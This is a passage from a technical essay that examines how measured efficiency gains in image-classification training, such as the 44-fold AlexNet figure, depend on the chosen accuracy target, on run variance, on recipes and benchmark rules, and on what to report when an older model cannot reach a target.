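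The 83.0% matches the result on the 2010 test images, but Hernandez and Brown used the 2012 validation images. The closest match to their set-up is the single network's 81.8% on those validation images, which is still 2.7 points above their target. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since they were unsure whether the original result used a single crop.

Raising the target from 79.1% to 81.8% is a large change where the accuracy curve is flat. At the rate the retrained AlexNet was improving when its run ended, gaining those 2.7 points would take about 250 more epochs. Improvement would also keep slowing, so the network would probably never reach 81.8%. SqueezeNet passed the 79.1% target but also ended its run below 81.8%.

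Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of about 63% could come from the 2010 test images or from the seven combined networks. In one place they print "36.7 top-1 accuracy" for AlexNet, but 36.7% is the error rate of the seven networks, which makes their accuracy 63.3%. This looks like a slip in wording, since the appendix gives the accuracy as around 0.63. Still, a reader who took 36.7% as the target would assume a far easier task.

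The two studies therefore use AlexNet's name for different accuracy targets. The single network with 81.8% top-5 accuracy scored 59.3% on top-1, and a network with only 79.1% top-5 accuracy would very likely score lower. Measured in top-1 accuracy, the 63% target is probably at least four percentage points higher than the target behind the 44-fold gain.

### Variation between repeated runs

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so two runs with identical settings take different amounts of time to reach the target, and one of them may miss it. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, ran most of the leading entries from the Stanford competition five times and the last one in the table four times. Variation here means the standard deviation divided by the average time, and a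 TPU is a Google chip for training neural networks.

| Entry | Variation in time to target | Runs that reached it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, one 8-GPU server | 5.3% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, four servers | 11.2% | 60% |
| ResNet-50, eight servers | 9.2% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, sixteen servers | 12.2% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, one TPU | 4.5% | 100% |
| AmoebaNet-D, one TPU | 2.3% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, half a TPU pod | 2.5% | 100% |

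The four server entries changed the image size during training, which seems to make reaching the target less reliable. In five runs, a success rate of 80% means one failure and 60% means two. Dahl and colleagues' benchmark has a higher failure rate by design, because its ResNet-50 target is the median result of 20 repeated runs, so only half of those runs reach it.

Coleman and colleagues also analysed official entries to MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed. Most of the variation in training time came from the number of epochs and very little from the time per epoch, so counting FLOPs instead of minutes would not remove it.

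They still consider time to accuracy a largely stable measure. Differences of up to about 14% are hard to tell from chance, but a twofold difference is easy to detect. If each network's compute varied by 12%, the 44-fold gain would typically range from about 37 to 52, and the halving time from 14.7 to 16.1 months. Random variation of this size can't explain the gain, but it could easily reorder networks with similar multipliers, such as ShuffleNet at 21 and ShuffleNet v2 at 25.

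The 12% figure may be too low for a network that reaches the target early in training. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) shows five ResNet-50 runs that differ only in random seed, and accuracy fluctuates much more in the first 30 epochs than later. Most of Hernandez and Brown's newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy during that early period. Fluctuations have less effect when accuracy is rising steeply. At two points per epoch, a one-point fluctuation shifts the crossing by only half an epoch, but that is an eighth of the total for a network that reaches the target at epoch 4.

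AlexNet's accuracy fluctuates little late in training, but it rises by only 0.011 points per epoch, so a difference of even 0.05 points can shift when it reaches the target by nearly five epochs. Recording the first epoch that reaches the target also favours lucky runs, since a brief spike in accuracy is enough.

To reduce the effect of chance, MLPerf requires five runs for image tasks, drops the fastest and slowest, and averages the other three. Mattson and colleagues chose five runs so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5% of each other. Hernandez and Brown give only one epoch count for each network, so their results don't show how much the 44-fold gain would change with different random seeds.

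## Why do the cheapest model and the best recipe change with the target?

Raising the accuracy target by a few points can change which network or training recipe needs the least compute. ShuffleNet v2 held the efficiency record at AlexNet-level accuracy in 2018, with a multiplier of 25, but its final accuracy is far below ResNet-50 level. The most efficient network changes with the target because small networks use little compute per image but stop improving early. The best recipe also changes, because techniques that raise the accuracy of a long run often slow down a short one.

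### Network size and the target

A larger network does more work on each image but usually needs fewer epochs, so the cheapest size is the one at which the product of the two is smallest. Hernandez and Brown's counts at AlexNet-level accuracy (79.1% top-5) show how the trade works out for several well-known networks:

| Network | Forward FLOPs per image | Epochs to 79.1% | Training compute (10^15 FLOP) | Efficiency multiplier |
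| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 1.70 billion | 15 | 97.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 3.43 billion | 9 | 118.5 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.86 billion | 8 | 118.6 | 2.2 |
| AlexNet | 0.77 billion | 90 | 266.1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 11.46 billion | 7 | 308.0 | 0.86 |
| VGG-11 | 7.98 billion | 12 | 367.7 | 0.72 |

Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 doubles the work per image and cuts the epochs by 40%, so the total work rises by about a fifth. Wide ResNet-50 does three times as much work per image as ResNet-50 and saves only one epoch. At a target this low, even a good network needs several passes through the data, so a larger network can save few epochs.

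The small network loses its advantage at a higher target because it needs more and more epochs as it nears its highest accuracy. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 88 epochs and got about 72.5% top-1 accuracy, even after averaging its predictions over several views of each test image. ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, so the cheapest ResNet in the table is of little use to someone who needs that accuracy.

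Of the six networks that held the efficiency record at AlexNet-level accuracy (79.1% top-5), only EfficientNet-b0 can also reach 92.9%. In Hernandez and Brown's runs, GoogLeNet ended at 88.0% top-5, MobileNet at 71.0% top-1, and the first ShuffleNet at 64.6% top-1. They list no final accuracy for the ShuffleNet v2 that held the record, but a version 1.5 times as wide reached only 69.3% top-1. A history of efficiency at the higher target would therefore need an almost entirely different list of networks.

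Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 and reached 79.1% with 2.1 times less compute than the original needed, which shows the effect of size directly. They applied EfficientNet's scaling rule in reverse, twice, which made the network 1.4 times shallower and 1.2 times narrower and lowered the image resolution by a factor of 1.3. FLOPs grow in proportion to depth and with the square of both width and resolution, so each image took about 3.4 times less compute. The shrunken network must have needed about 13 epochs instead of 8, but at this target the compute saved on each image outweighed the extra epochs.

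That 2.1-fold saving is as large as ResNet-50's advantage over AlexNet. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 4.7-fold, slightly more than GoogLeNet's 4.3. A ResNet of the right size could therefore have taken the AlexNet-level record from GoogLeNet in December 2015. GoogLeNet instead held it for 31 months. Resizing might have improved GoogLeNet too, but Hernandez and Brown don't report trying it. They judged that AlexNet, ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 were close to the right size for the target, so a mismatch in size probably explains little of the 44-fold gain.

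One way to remove the mismatch is to let each design use whichever size is cheapest at the target:

C_design(a) = the smallest C_s(a) over all sizes s

where C_s(a) is the compute that size *s* needs to reach accuracy *a*. A multiplier calculated from these minimum costs compares the designs themselves. A multiplier between two single networks also includes how well each network happens to fit the target. The drawback is the number of runs, since every design needs training at several sizes.

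### Curves that cross and curves that don't

Changing the target can reverse the ranking of two methods only if their curves cross. In Hernandez and Brown's plot, VGG-11 does not beat ResNet-50 at any target. AlexNet also needs less compute than VGG-11 at every accuracy both models reach, although VGG-11 reaches a higher maximum accuracy.

Whether GoogLeNet or ResNet-50 needs less compute depends on the accuracy target. GoogLeNet reached 79.1% with half the compute of ResNet-50, but it stopped improving at 88.0%, while ResNet-50 reached 92.8%. The ranking must therefore change somewhere above 79.1% and no later than 88.0%. A researcher who compared the two at 79.1% would conclude that ResNet-50, the 2015 design, was less efficient than the older GoogLeNet, but at 90% they would have no figure for GoogLeNet.

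### Techniques for short and long runs

Training recipes can cross in the same way even when the network stays fixed. Portes, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Benchmarking of Accuracy vs. Training Time with Cyclic Learning Rates*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 epochs. Each run had a learning-rate schedule stretched to its own length, and they repeated it with three random seeds. The final accuracies therefore trace something close to a cost curve, with training time in place of FLOPs. They then added four techniques, separately and in combination:

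- Blurpool slightly blurs the network's internal images before shrinking them. It added about 2 percentage points in short runs and nothing after 256 epochs.
- Label smoothing trains the network to be a little less than certain of the correct label. It improved accuracy only in longer runs.
- MixUp blends pairs of training images and their labels. It also helped later in training, partly by preventing overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones.
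- Channels Last changes the order in which the computer stores image data. It cut a 512-epoch run from about 40 hours to about 30 without changing what the network learns.

Channels Last makes every epoch faster by the same factor, so its speedup is about 1.3x at every accuracy target. It saves no FLOPs. The benefits of the other three techniques depend on the target. Blurpool's speedup shrinks towards 1x (no gain) as the target rises, while label smoothing and MixUp are worth using only for targets that take a long training run to reach.

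Producing such a curve takes a lot of training, since the six runs add up to 1,008 epochs. Portes and colleagues roughly halved this by using a single 512-epoch run. The learning rate falls and jumps back up in cycles that double in length from 8 epochs to 256, and the accuracy at the end of each cycle gives one point on the curve. For plain ResNet-50, these points differed from the separate runs by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. With label smoothing or MixUp they were about 0.4 points too low, though they preserved the relative merits of the techniques. An error of 0.4 points doesn't matter when choosing between methods that are far apart, but it could change a multiplier considerably where the curve is flat.

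### One technique at several targets

We can use Jordan's experiments to calculate how a single technique's multiplier changes with the accuracy target. The experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, which is far quicker to train on than ImageNet. One of the techniques is Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image so that the network can't rely on any one part of it. Jordan trained the same small convolutional network with and without Cutout for 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs and averaged 400 runs of each kind.

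| Epochs | Accuracy without Cutout | Accuracy with Cutout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 94.02% | 92.81% |
| 20 | 94.65% | 94.17% |
| 40 | 94.82% | 94.90% |
| 80 | 94.87% | 95.24% |

We can turn these accuracies into multipliers by taking each accuracy reached without Cutout as a target and estimating how many epochs the version with Cutout would need to reach it. Cutout doesn't change the network's FLOPs per image, so the ratio of epochs is also the ratio of compute. The third column below is interpolated between the published runs.

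| Target | Epochs without Cutout | Epochs with Cutout (estimated) | Multiplier for Cutout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94.02% | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 94.65% | 20 | 32 | 0.6 |
| 94.82% | 40 | 38 | 1.1 |
| 94.87% | 80 | 39 | 2.1 |
| 95.24% | not reached in 80 | 80 | none |

Cutout nearly doubles the training needed to reach 94.02% and halves the training needed to reach 94.87%. Most of this change happens within the last quarter of a percentage point, where more training without Cutout barely improves accuracy. This also makes the 2.1 the least certain multiplier, because a tiny error in the 80-epoch accuracy corresponds to many epochs. The direction of the change is secure, however, because Cutout lowers accuracy by 1.2 points at 10 epochs and raises it by nearly 0.4 at 80, while the uncertainty in each average is only about 0.014 points.

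A technique can also help at every target but by different amounts. Most recipes mirror each training image at random, so an image often appears in the same orientation for several epochs in a row. Jordan alternated the two orientations instead. Without Cutout, and with the usual averaging over several views of each test image, he estimated a speedup of 5% at 10 epochs, 21% at 20, 36% at 40 and 32% at 80. Longer runs contain more of the repetition that alternating removes. Adding Cutout, which also varies the images, reduced the gain to 1% at 10 epochs and 14% at 80.

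These percentages depend partly on how one draws the curve between measured points. In one case, Jordan fitted a smooth power law and got a speedup of 27%, but notes that straight-line interpolation between the same points would have given 52%.

A technique's multiplier also depends on the rest of the recipe. An early version of Jordan's recipe took 21 epochs to reach 94%, and initializing most of the filters to pass their input through unchanged cut that by 3 epochs. His finished recipe takes 9.9 epochs, and removing this initialization adds 2.9. The saving in epochs is nearly the same, but the multiplier is 1.17 in the slow recipe and 1.29 in the fast one. Jordan found this additive pattern for nearly all his techniques, so a multiplier measured in one recipe may not carry over to another even when the target is the same.

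### Recipes built for a particular target

Jordan published a separate method for each of three targets. The times are for one A100, a data-centre graphics chip from NVIDIA.

| Accuracy | Epochs | Time | Training compute | Main changes from the previous method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94.01% | 9.9 | 3.83 seconds | 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP | none |
| 95.01% | 15 | 10.4 seconds | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | wider network |
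| 96.05% | 40 | 46.3 seconds | 7.2 × 10^15 FLOP | deeper and wider network, Cutout |

Compiling the program in advance lowers the time for 94% to 3.29 seconds without changing the training. Reaching 95% takes about four times as much compute as reaching 94%, and reaching 96% takes about five times as much as reaching 95%. Jordan observes that the three points lie on a nearly straight line when compute and error are both on logarithmic axes. Along that line, compute rises with roughly the seventh power of the factor by which error falls, though three points are too few to extrapolate far.

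Training the 94% method for longer would have been a poor way to reach 95%. In the Cutout experiment, its network reached only 94.87% after 80 epochs without Cutout. That takes about 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP, twice what the dedicated 95% method uses. To keep compute near its minimum, both the network and the recipe have to change.

The speedups at these targets aren't equally well documented. At 94%, Jordan's compiled method is 1.9 times faster than the previous record of 6.3 seconds, but he gives no previous record for 95% or 96%. Standard ResNet-18 training with Cutout also reaches about 96%, and he says it takes five to ten times as long as his 96% method. However, only his result benefits from averaging several views of each test image.

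MosaicML did something similar for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three recipes named Mild, Medium and Hot. Mild suits runs of up to 60 epochs and targets up to 78.1% top-1 accuracy. Medium suits runs of 60 to 240 epochs and targets from 78.1% to 79.5%, and Hot suits longer runs and accuracies up to about 81%. *Blazingly Fast Computer Vision Training with the Mosaic ResNet and Composer* explains that the recipes differ mainly in how much regularisation they use (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training images too closely). Long runs benefit from more regularisation, but too much of it hurts short runs.

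Several of MosaicML's tests show this. In 30-epoch runs, combining MixUp with label smoothing gave lower accuracy than either alone, so the Mild recipe leaves MixUp out. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly, needs a second gradient calculation at each step where it is active. Using it every fifth step instead of every tenth added 17 minutes to a 180-epoch run without improving accuracy. At 450 epochs, the same change added 41 minutes and raised accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

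RandAugment, which applies a randomly chosen distortion to each training image, is the clearest example of how the best recipe depends on the accuracy target. It reduced the number of images processed per second by 18%, so it only slows training at targets the recipe can reach without it. But none of MosaicML's more than 500 development runs without RandAugment exceeded 79.87% accuracy, however long they lasted.

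MosaicML compared its recipes with the best available alternatives at each accuracy, all on one machine with eight A100 chips:

| Top-1 accuracy | MosaicML recipe | Time | Alternative | Its time | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 76.6% | Mild | 25.3 minutes | standard NVIDIA settings | 180 minutes | 7.1 |
| 78.1% | Mild | 52.4 minutes | timm A3 | about 130 minutes | 2.5 |
| 79.8–79.9% | Hot | 255 minutes | timm A2 | 501 minutes | 2.0 |
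| 80.9–81.0% | Hot | 880 minutes | PyTorch recipe | 1,439 minutes | 1.6 |

The timm recipes come from *ResNet strikes back* (2021), which used newer training techniques to bring an unchanged ResNet-50 to 80.4% accuracy. Elsewhere, MosaicML reports 980 minutes for 81.03% accuracy, which would lower the last speedup to about 1.5.

Each row uses a different baseline, so the drop from sevenfold to less than twofold as the target rises does not show that progress slows. The standard NVIDIA settings never exceed 76.7% accuracy, so MosaicML had to compare against stronger, more recent recipes at the higher targets. Those recipes already included much of the progress that the sevenfold figure measures.

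Even the sevenfold figure depends on how close the target is to the old recipe's maximum accuracy. MosaicML also entered the Mild recipe in MLPerf, where the target was 75.9%. According to figures published by Databricks, that entry took 23.8 minutes and MosaicML's own baseline, again derived from NVIDIA's settings, took 110.5 minutes, a speedup of about 4.6 times. Raising the target to 76.6% added only 6% to the Mild recipe's time but 63% to the baseline's. The two comparisons may not have used exactly the same timing rules, so these percentages are approximate, but they fit the pattern found for AlexNet, where the last few tenths of a point took a large part of the old method's compute.

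The best recipe for a target can also depend on whether the researcher wants to save time or FLOPs. At high targets, heavy image distortion can slow training by burdening the CPU. MosaicML compared two rented machines with the same number and type of A100 chips. Both ran the Mild recipe at nearly the same speed, but one ran the Hot recipe only 64% as fast as the other. Jordan could have cut the FLOPs of his 96% method by almost 20% by using smaller filters and training for 45 epochs, but this wouldn't have saved any time on an A100.

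### How timed benchmarks chose their targets

Organisers of training competitions have to fix a target before anyone enters, and competitors then tune their methods to it. The target in DAWNBench was 93% top-5 accuracy. To see how a lower target would have changed the results, its organisers, Coleman and colleagues, plotted training times for targets from 90% to 93%. They included two submitted entries and two runs of their own, with aggressive learning-rate schedules meant to reach 91% or 92% as quickly as possible. Their own runs reached the lower targets up to twice as fast as the submitted entries but never reached 93%.

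Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* concludes that a target close to the best accuracy of the day is critical if the goal is a high-quality network. The ranking was fairly stable among methods that all reached high accuracy, but a lower target would have let methods win that couldn't produce a highly accurate network. For someone who needs only 91%, a fast run scheduled to stop there gives a better estimate of the training time than the submitted entries, which were planned for 93%.

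MLPerf set its first ResNet-50 target at 74.9% top-1 accuracy and raised it to 75.9% for the next round, six months later. Mattson and colleagues accept the longer runs that a high target requires because early accuracy varies more between runs, which makes comparisons less reliable. They also note that runs using shortcuts that damage the final result could still reach a low target. For example, lower-precision arithmetic speeds up each step, but the loss of accuracy may appear only after tens of epochs, and some number formats never match full precision.

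However, the organisers set some targets slightly below the best published results so that runs would reach them consistently and in different software. Raising a target between rounds also means that the times can't be compared directly. The best results on 16-chip systems were 1.3 times faster on average in the second round, even though some tasks had become harder. Part of that gain came from rule changes, but where the target rose, the ratio of the two times understates the improvement at the old target.

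A target can also be too high to distinguish between methods. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) points out that time to a target is useful only if a large enough share of the algorithms reach it. Only one entry in the first AlgoPerf competition reached the ResNet-50 target reliably, but Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) found that three others had reached it in at least one of five repetitions and fallen just short in the rest. All three got the same score for that task as an algorithm that had learned nothing. The organisers had set the target by the same procedure as for the other tasks, and they suggest that the settings they searched may have suited ResNet-50 unusually well.

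The AlgoPerf results of October 2026 show how much the choice of target can matter. None of the 13 entries reached the ResNet-50 target of about 77.4% top-1 accuracy. Kasimbeg and colleagues then recalculated the results with every target made 10% easier, which lowered the ResNet-50 target to about 69.7%. Six entries reached it. The fastest used 11% of the time allowed and the next fastest 40%, a difference that could not be seen at the original target.

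On the other ImageNet task, the ranking reversed. The network here is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Four entries reached the original target, and their times at the two accuracies were:

| Training algorithm | Share of time budget to reach 77.3% | Share to reach 69.6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAdamW | 75% | 51% |
| Muon | 80% | 48% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, second version | 88% | 27% |
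| Schedule-Free AdamW, first version | 91% | 27% |

NAdamW was the slowest of the four methods at the 69.6% accuracy target and the fastest at 77.3%. The second version of Schedule-Free AdamW was 1.9 times as fast as NAdamW at the lower target but only 0.85 times as fast at the higher one.

Part of the reversal probably arises because the time to reach the lower accuracy was measured in runs planned for the higher one. Schedule-Free AdamW keeps a running average of the network's weights, so it doesn't need a schedule that lowers the learning rate by a set time. Algorithms that do use such a schedule gain much of their accuracy near its end. An NAdamW run planned to stop at 69.6% accuracy might well get there before using 51% of the budget, which would narrow the gap. Nobody has published runs planned for the lower accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

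Easier targets also changed the overall ranking, which combines nine tasks, most of them outside image classification. When the targets became 10% easier, one entry rose from twelfth place to second, and the entry that had been second fell to seventh. When they became 12% easier, a version of Muon rose from sixth to first. Many entries had similar scores, so their ranks changed more than their scores did.

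Lowering every target by the same percentage saves much more time on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% lower, the baseline algorithm needed about 5% of its original time on a task of predicting ad clicks, but about 75% on a language task. The time saved depends on how flat the learning curve is near the original target, so lowering targets by a fixed percentage or a fixed number of points doesn't make them equally demanding across tasks.

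## What if the older model cannot reach the target at any cost?

None of the pre-2015 networks that Hernandez and Brown retrained reached ResNet-50-level accuracy (92.9% top-5). Those in their accuracy table all fell at least 4.9 points short, so none can serve as a baseline for an efficiency multiplier at that target.

| Network | Year | Final top-5 accuracy, retrained | Distance from 92.9% | Accuracy listed for the original |
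| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 79.0% | 13.9 points | 83.0% |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 86.8% | 6.1 points | 93.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 88.0% | 4.9 points | 89.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 92.8% | 0.1 points | 93.3% |

Even Hernandez and Brown's own copy of the network that defines the target misses it if the target is applied strictly. The 93.0% listed for the original VGG would meet the target, but it doesn't come from the single-crop test they used. PyTorch's copy of VGG-11 reached 88.6%.

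### Why more compute does not close the gap

Training the older model for longer may not close the gap. AlexNet gained 0.3 points in its last 28 epochs and would need almost 14 more points to reach the target, with its rate of improvement still falling. Longer training can also lower accuracy. *ResNet strikes back* compares 25 networks trained with recipes of 100, 300 and 600 epochs. ResNet-50 improved with each longer recipe, but EfficientNet-B4 fell from 82.4% top-1 accuracy at 300 epochs to 81.6% at 600. One version of EfficientNetV2 did best at 100 epochs (82.3%) and worst at 600 (80.6%). The recipes differ in more than length, and the paper's explanation is that long runs and larger networks usually need more regularisation than these recipes supplied.

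The other remedy is to spend the compute on a bigger network of the old design. Kaiming He and colleagues tried this with "plain" networks in the style of VGG and compared them with networks that were identical except for added shortcuts. Each network trained for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images, or about 120 epochs. The figures below are top-1 errors, averaged over ten crops of each image.

| Layers | Forward FLOPs per image | Error without shortcuts | Error with shortcuts |
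| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Doubling the work per image made the plain network slightly worse and the network with shortcuts 2.85 points better. Kaiming He and colleagues call the plain network's decline degradation. The 34-layer plain network also made more errors than the 18-layer one on its training images, throughout the run, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. The deeper network has enough capacity to do as well as the shallower one. If it had the 18-layer network's weights and its extra layers passed their input through unchanged, the two networks would make identical guesses. A solution at least that good therefore exists, but training failed to find it.

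Researchers often blame training problems in deep networks on vanishing gradients, where the signal that adjusts the weights fades as it travels back through the layers. Kaiming He and colleagues thought this cause unlikely, since they used batch normalisation and checked that the gradients kept a healthy size. They conjectured instead that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later work.

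If the conjecture is right, "at any cost" is too strong, because the plain network might match the 25.03% error after an impractically large number of steps. The multiplier for shortcuts at that error would then be very large but finite. If training instead settles permanently at a worse solution, there is no multiplier. A run of practical length can't distinguish between the two. The experiment also tested only depth. Hernandez and Brown don't report wider or otherwise larger versions of AlexNet or GoogLeNet, so their work doesn't show how accurate those designs could get at their best size.

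### The ceiling moves with the recipe and the data

A method's ceiling is the highest accuracy it approaches with fixed training data, however much compute it gets. The method here includes both the network and the training recipe. *ResNet strikes back* shows how much the recipe matters by varying it while leaving ResNet-50 unchanged. The last column below is calculated from the number of epochs and the size of the training images.

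| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Epochs | Top-1 accuracy | Training compute relative to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 75.3% | 1 |
| PyTorch | 90 | 76.1% | 1 |
| A3, 2021 | 100, on smaller images | 78.1% | 0.57 |
| A2, 2021 | 300 | 79.8% | 3.3 |
| A1, 2021 | 600 | 80.4% | 6.7 |

A target of 78% seems out of reach for ResNet-50 with the 2015 recipe, but with the A3 recipe the same network passes it using little more than half the original compute. Whether the newer method has a multiplier at 78% therefore depends on whether the older model can be trained with later recipes. Allowing them produces more usable multipliers, but doing so credits the old method with later ideas. Keeping the 2015 recipe makes sense for measuring all algorithmic progress, but for comparing network designs it is better to train both with the best recipe available.

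The second choice affects which network can reach a high target. EfficientNet-b1 beats ResNet-50 by 79.1% to 76.1% when each uses its customary recipe, but with A1, ResNet-50 leads by 80.4% to 79.2%. A1 hardly helped EfficientNet-b1 because its customary recipe was already good, so part of its apparent accuracy advantage came from training rather than design. EfficientNet-b1 still uses only about a sixth of ResNet-50's FLOPs per image. The comparison favours ResNet-50 somewhat, because the team tuned A1 for that network.

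"ResNet Strikes Back" compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many weights, using two 300-epoch training recipes, one tuned for each model. With the recipe tuned for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 scored 79.9% and DeiT-S 79.6%. With the recipe tuned for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scored 79.2% and DeiT-S 80.4%. Only DeiT-S with its own recipe reached 80%, so the other three combinations have no figure for the compute needed to reach that target.

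The highest accuracy a model can reach also depends partly on chance. The same team trained ResNet-50 with A2 a hundred times, changing only the random seed, and the final accuracies ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with an average of 79.72%. Only a few of those runs would reach a target of 79.9%.

An older and much smaller example separates the effect of the recipe from the effect of the data. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues made in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original data seem to have disappeared, so Karpathy built a substitute from a later collection of digits. He tried to improve the result with modern methods: a different measure of error, a newer optimiser, small random shifts of the images, simpler activation functions, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network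 during training.

| Training method | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 | 50,000 | 54 |
| Modern | 50,000 | 24 |

Training the 1989 version for more passes, without the other changes, made no substantial difference, so the old method seems unable to reach a target of 32 mistakes on the old data. Using seven times as many images alone cut its mistakes from 82 to 54, which still missed the target. Because more data can improve the old method this much, a limit on its accuracy means little unless the data stay fixed.

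Erdil and Besiroglu describe the improvement as needing no additional compute. That is true of running the finished network but not of training it, since the best version on the small dataset took 80 passes through the images instead of 23. The drop from 82 mistakes to 32 is therefore a gain in capability, not a saving of training compute at equal accuracy.

### The limit set by the labels

Part of the ceiling on ImageNet accuracy comes from the labels, not the method. Each picture has only one label, so a network can recognise everything in it and still be marked wrong. A correct answer is also marked wrong when the label itself is mistaken.

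*ResNet strikes back* gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. It also tests its networks on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the validation images that can accept several answers for one picture. ResNet-50 with the A1 recipe scored 80.4% on the original labels and 85.7% on the new ones, so its measured error rate fell by about a quarter. Accepting several answers makes the test easier in itself, so this drop doesn't measure how many of the original labels are wrong.

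Relabelling also narrows the gaps between networks. The largest ResNet variant in the study, with 269 layers, made 15% fewer mistakes than ResNet-50 when scored on the original labels, but only 8% fewer on the new ones. Networks may therefore differ at high accuracy targets partly because some are better at predicting which label the original annotators chose.

The labels limit how high measured accuracy can go, and records are now high enough for that limit to matter. Erdil and Besiroglu put the best top-1 accuracy without extra training data at about 87% in 2021. By their figures, ViT-e, a very large vision transformer trained on many more images, reached about 91%, which is 27.6 points above AlexNet. Near the limit, every method needs much more compute for each further tenth of a point. No method can reach a target above the limit, so newer models have no compute figure there either.

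### What to report when there is no multiplier

It is accurate to call the multiplier undefined, but a history of progress built only from defined multipliers leaves out every target the old methods could not reach, and those are the targets where new methods helped most. Researchers have tried several ways to assign a number in these cases.

One is a lower bound. The old network spent a known amount of compute and failed, so reaching the target must cost it at least that much, provided that no better-planned run of the same network would have succeeded for less. EfficientNet-b1 needed about 2.2 teraflop/s-days to reach 92.9%. Dividing the full 90-epoch cost of each older network by that figure gives:

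| Older network | Compute spent without reaching 92.9% | Lower bound on the multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 3.1 teraflop/s-days | 1.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8.0 teraflop/s-days | 3.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.9 teraflop/s-days | 14 |

These bounds are valid but nearly useless for comparing the networks. They reflect how much compute each network used without reaching the target, so AlexNet has the smallest bound, even though it finished furthest from the target, and VGG-11 has the largest.

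A second option is to set a maximum amount of compute and record that maximum whenever the old method fails. Researchers who study optimisation software have used similar limits for years. These programs, called solvers, find the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, ran twelve releases of the solver CPLEX on 1,892 real problems with a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours). He compared each release with the one before it, recording 30,000 seconds for a release that failed on a problem the other solved and leaving out problems that neither solved. Multiplying the average improvements together gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000-fold.

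Hernandez and Brown cite this work as a parallel to their own and point out that the cap makes the early, weak solvers look faster than they were. A problem that would have taken an old release ten years counts as eight hours. They therefore consider the total gain conservative and expect it to be sensitive to the cap. They also caution that Bixby ran a solver company and had an incentive to find large gains.

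Bixby's method also chains together comparisons of successive releases, which can have the opposite effect and inflate the measured speed-up. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites Lodi's direct comparison of the same first and last releases, CPLEX 1.2 and CPLEX 11, on a similar number of problems. Lodi found an average speed-up of 67.9, compared with 29,000 from Bixby's chain. The choice of problems may explain some of the difference, but the chaining is the likelier cause. For any one problem, the step-by-step ratios multiply to the direct ratio between the first release and the last, but the averages don't, because each step leaves out the problems that were still too hard for both releases. CPLEX 1.2 could finish only 15% of Lodi's problems within 30,000 seconds, so the early steps in Bixby's chain probably cover only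 a small and changing part of the collection.

Efficiency gains on ImageNet can also be chained, since each pair of neighbouring networks shares a target that both can reach, but the product doesn't measure the gain at a single target. ResNet-50 was 2.2 times as efficient as AlexNet at 79.1%, and EfficientNet-b1 was about 7 times as efficient as ResNet-50 at 92.9%. Multiplying these gives about 15, whereas EfficientNet-b0's measured gain over AlexNet at 79.1% is 44. There is no measured gain over AlexNet at 92.9%, because AlexNet can't reach that target.

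Koch and colleagues tested how much a cap can distort a result. On one modern machine they ran the best solvers from around 2001 and the best from 2020. On the mixed-integer problems that both generations could finish within a day, the new solvers were about 50 times as fast. But the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in the main collection, even with 24 hours for each. The new ones solved those 149 in an average of 104 seconds. To produce one figure for the whole collection, the researchers then entered the time limit for every failure, or ten or a hundred times the limit as a penalty:

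| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

All six "speed-ups" describe the same two generations of software. The same would happen with networks. If we record AlexNet's failure to reach 92.9% as 100 times its original compute, EfficientNet-b1 gets a multiplier of about 140. Recording it as 10,000 times raises the multiplier to 14,000, although we have learned nothing new about either network.

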